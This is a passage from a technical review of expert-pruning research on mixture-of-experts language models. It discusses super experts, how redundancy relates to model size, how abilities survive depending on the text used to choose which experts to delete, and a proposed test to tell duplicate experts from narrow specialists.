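*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a few experts are indispensable. The researchers removed only the early-layer experts whose largest output values far exceed those of nearly all other experts.

| Model | Super experts removed | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 |
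| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 |

The tests for DeepSeek-R1 were harder than those for the other models, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable. Removing random experts from DeepSeek-R1 left its average at 75.5. Su and colleagues count 15,677 experts in the model, or 61 layers of 257. That total appears to include the shared experts, and it counts routed experts in three layers that have none.

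In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three super experts are in three successive early layers, and each adds to a few enormous values in the hidden state. Later attention layers rely on these values to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the enormous values disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed.

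The same super experts stood out on several kinds of text and in both the base and chat versions of the models. Other experts clearly can't replace them, but they don't appear to represent a concept, so being unique doesn't make an expert interpretable. Super experts also don't explain all the severe damage caused by removing single experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite they are in layers 3 and 4, but masking one member of the "standing committee" in layer 10 was enough to ruin the model's exam answers.

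Super experts make the random-deletion result harder to interpret. If all ten of DeepSeek-R1's super experts are routed, deleting a random half of the experts has only about a 0.1% chance of keeping all ten. The low score of 17.4 could therefore come largely from losing some of them, even if many ordinary experts were interchangeable. Deleting the least-used half may have removed super experts too. A better control would keep the super experts and delete others at random.

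### Does the dispensable share grow with size?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that duplication grows with size, in *MoNE*. They replaced each deleted expert with a constant vector equal to its average output, and looked for the largest share of experts they could replace while losing no more than about one percentage point. The last column gives the loss when they replaced a quarter of the experts.

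| Model | Total parameters | Largest share replaced | Loss at 25%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 7 billion | 16% | 5.6 |
| Moonlight | 16 billion | 16% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 20% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 24% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57 billion | 25% | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models contain more redundancy. The pattern is suggestive, but the two models in the middle of the table differ less than their 20% and 24% imply, since they lost almost the same amount at 25%. The models also differ in training and in expert size. The nine tests cover common sense, general knowledge and short inferences, but not coding or mathematical problem-solving.

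Another method shows a less consistent relationship with model size. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, added experts to the retained set one at a time, each time choosing the one that best filled in what was still missing from the layer's output. With half the experts deleted, the smallest model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, kept 77% of its average score on six tests, gpt-oss-20b kept 90%, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 93%, and the largest, Mixtral 8x7B, kept 89%.

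Lasby and colleagues tested models across a much wider range of sizes. Deleting experts lowered multiple-choice scores by 22 points in the smallest model and by 6 and 14 points in the two largest, which might mean that experts in larger models are more redundant. However, they chose which experts to delete from the two largest models using more text and longer passages, including examples of tool use and software repair. A better choice of experts could account for much of the difference. On coding, GLM-4.5-Air lost more than Qwen3-30B-A3B, although GLM-4.5-Air is over three times as large.

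The closest comparison is between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B, which both select 8 of 128 experts per layer. Chen and colleagues kept all the experts available but ran fewer of them on each token. Mild cuts made little difference to either model, but the larger one tolerated severe cuts better. This is useful evidence about size because the expert counts are the same, but it shows only that the larger model depends less on the lower-ranked experts for each token. It might still need all of those experts for other tokens.

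Tolerance of expert deletion can also vary between models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 but is not a reasoning model. When Dong and colleagues kept only 64 experts per layer, chosen by subject, DeepSeek-V3-0324 retained 91% of its average score and DeepSeek-R1 retained 67%. Dong and colleagues suspect that deletion makes models worse at generating long answers. A comparison across sizes therefore has to match the models' post-training as well as their architecture.

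### Which abilities survive?

In these experiments, a model usually keeps the abilities that resemble the text used to choose the experts. Dong and colleagues used text from one subject to choose which half of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep, then tested the model on other subjects.

| Subject used to choose experts | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate science | Medicine | Finance | Operating-system tasks |
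|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts kept | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

The maths version did well enough on competition mathematics to make half the experts seem redundant, but it answered only half as many medical questions correctly and could barely operate a computer. Choosing the experts with general web text reduced the mathematics and programming scores to zero, which is worse than choosing at random. Lasby and colleagues also saw coding performance collapse when they used web text to choose which experts to delete.

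Qwen3-30B-A3B shows the same dependence within mathematics. Wang and colleagues chose half of its experts using grade-school problems. With the better of their two methods, the score on grade-school problems rose from 86.4% to 88.9%, but the score on harder competition problems fell from 90.0% to 51.6%. When Li and colleagues chose half the experts using Wikipedia text, the grade-school score fell from 89.1% to 53.1%. The two groups used different selection methods, but the choice of text probably explains much of the difference.

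After Wang and colleagues used English web text to choose half the experts, the model's score on Chinese exams fell from 86.2% to about 45%. Its score on a test of everyday English inference fell only from 79.6% to about 76%.

Including relevant examples doesn't always protect an ability. Lasby and colleagues included tool use in the text for Kimi-K2, but the model's score on multi-turn tool-use tasks still fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Its coding was nearly unaffected.

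When Chen and colleagues ran two experts per token instead of the usual eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model kept 60% of its score on short knowledge questions but only 13.5% on mathematics and coding. Small errors can accumulate over a long solution, even though every expert is still available. Permanently deleting experts can instead remove knowledge while leaving long calculations in a familiar subject intact. The two experiments test different kinds of redundancy, so evidence for one kind does not establish the other.

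### A removed expert may serve rare inputs

If removing an expert leaves a benchmark score unchanged, the expert might be a duplicate, contribute little on any text, or do work that the benchmark doesn't need. The last possibility matters most here because it would include narrow, concept-aligned experts. For example, removing an expert for Portuguese legal citations would not affect the score on a programming test, so pruning based on that test would remove it early.

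On text like the training data, load balancing should send roughly half of the routing to the deleted half of DeepSeek-R1's experts. Experts that seem unnecessary for mathematics are therefore probably used for other tasks. The losses in medicine and operating-system tasks support this.

An average over varied text can also hide narrow effects. Suppose a concept appears in one token in 100,000, and removing its expert raises the model's loss on those tokens by 2, a large increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.00002. Even a large benchmark might contain the concept only once or twice. By contrast, Dong and colleagues could detect the effect of deleting subject-specific experts because they deleted large groups and tested the matching subjects.

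Some experts may still be dispensable. MoNE's constant vectors give the same output for every token, so if one can replace an expert on all its inputs, that expert does little that depends on the input. Such an expert would be redundant without duplicating another, since no other expert has to take over its work. But Zhang and colleagues checked only overall scores, so they could have missed large errors on a few inputs.

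The result also depends on whether the remaining experts are trained further. When Zhang and colleagues removed a quarter of OLMoE's experts, its average score fell from 66.6 to 61.0. Training on another two billion tokens raised it to 64.2. A model pruned by a cruder method recovered from 50.1 to 64.1. The remaining experts can evidently learn some of the removed experts' work, but this does not show that they could already do it.

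### How to tell a duplicate from a specialist

A better test would start with the expert's own inputs. Researchers would run a very large and varied collection of text through the model and save the passages where the expert's weighted output is strongest, along with a random sample of its other inputs. They would then remove the expert and measure the loss on those passages and on ordinary text. If the loss rose sharply only on the expert's own passages, that would indicate a specialist, even if its concept is rare.

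If the loss hardly changed even there, the investigator would look for substitutes, starting with the experts that the router selects in its place and those with the most similar outputs on the same tokens. Let $L$ be the original loss, $L_a$ and $L_b$ the losses without expert $a$ or $b$, and $L_{ab}$ the loss without either. The extra damage from removing both is

$$(L_{ab} - L) - (L_a - L) - (L_b - L)$$

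If removing either expert alone raises the loss by 0.01 but removing both raises it by 0.50, the joint increase is 0.48 more than the sum of the separate ones, so each expert was compensating for the other's absence. With five duplicates, the loss might not rise until all five were removed, so testing pairs would not always reveal the duplication.

| The expert is | Ordinary text, expert removed | Its own strongest inputs, expert removed | The same inputs, substitutes also removed |
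|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate | little change | little change | sharp rise |
| Nearly inactive | little change | little change | little change beyond the substitutes' own effect |
| A narrow specialist | little change | sharp rise | sharp rise |

Standard benchmarks usually provide only the first column of results, where all three kinds of expert look the same.

Existing work on pairs doesn't fill this gap. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) accounts for pairs when choosing which experts to delete from three models of 35 to 122 billion parameters. For each pair, it averages the product of the two experts' weighted output lengths over the tokens on which both run. In GLM-4.5-Air, these pair terms were on average a third as large as the single-expert terms. At high deletion rates, the method beat REAP by an average of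 2.8 points on difficult software tasks.

The gain suggests that the effect of deleting a group differs from the sum of its members' separate effects. However, the pair term uses only the lengths of the outputs, so two experts that always produce the same vector get the same value as two that produce equally long but unrelated vectors. Tseng and colleagues' measure of how strongly experts act together therefore does not show whether one could replace the other.

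In the closest published test of whether experts can substitute for one another, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked a one-neuron "temporal" expert together with up to 99 of its neighbours, but at a much smaller scale. No one appears to have run such a test on individual experts in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The test would not require training a new model, and investigators could start with the experts that deletion methods rank lowest, since narrow specialists are most likely to have gone unnoticed among them.
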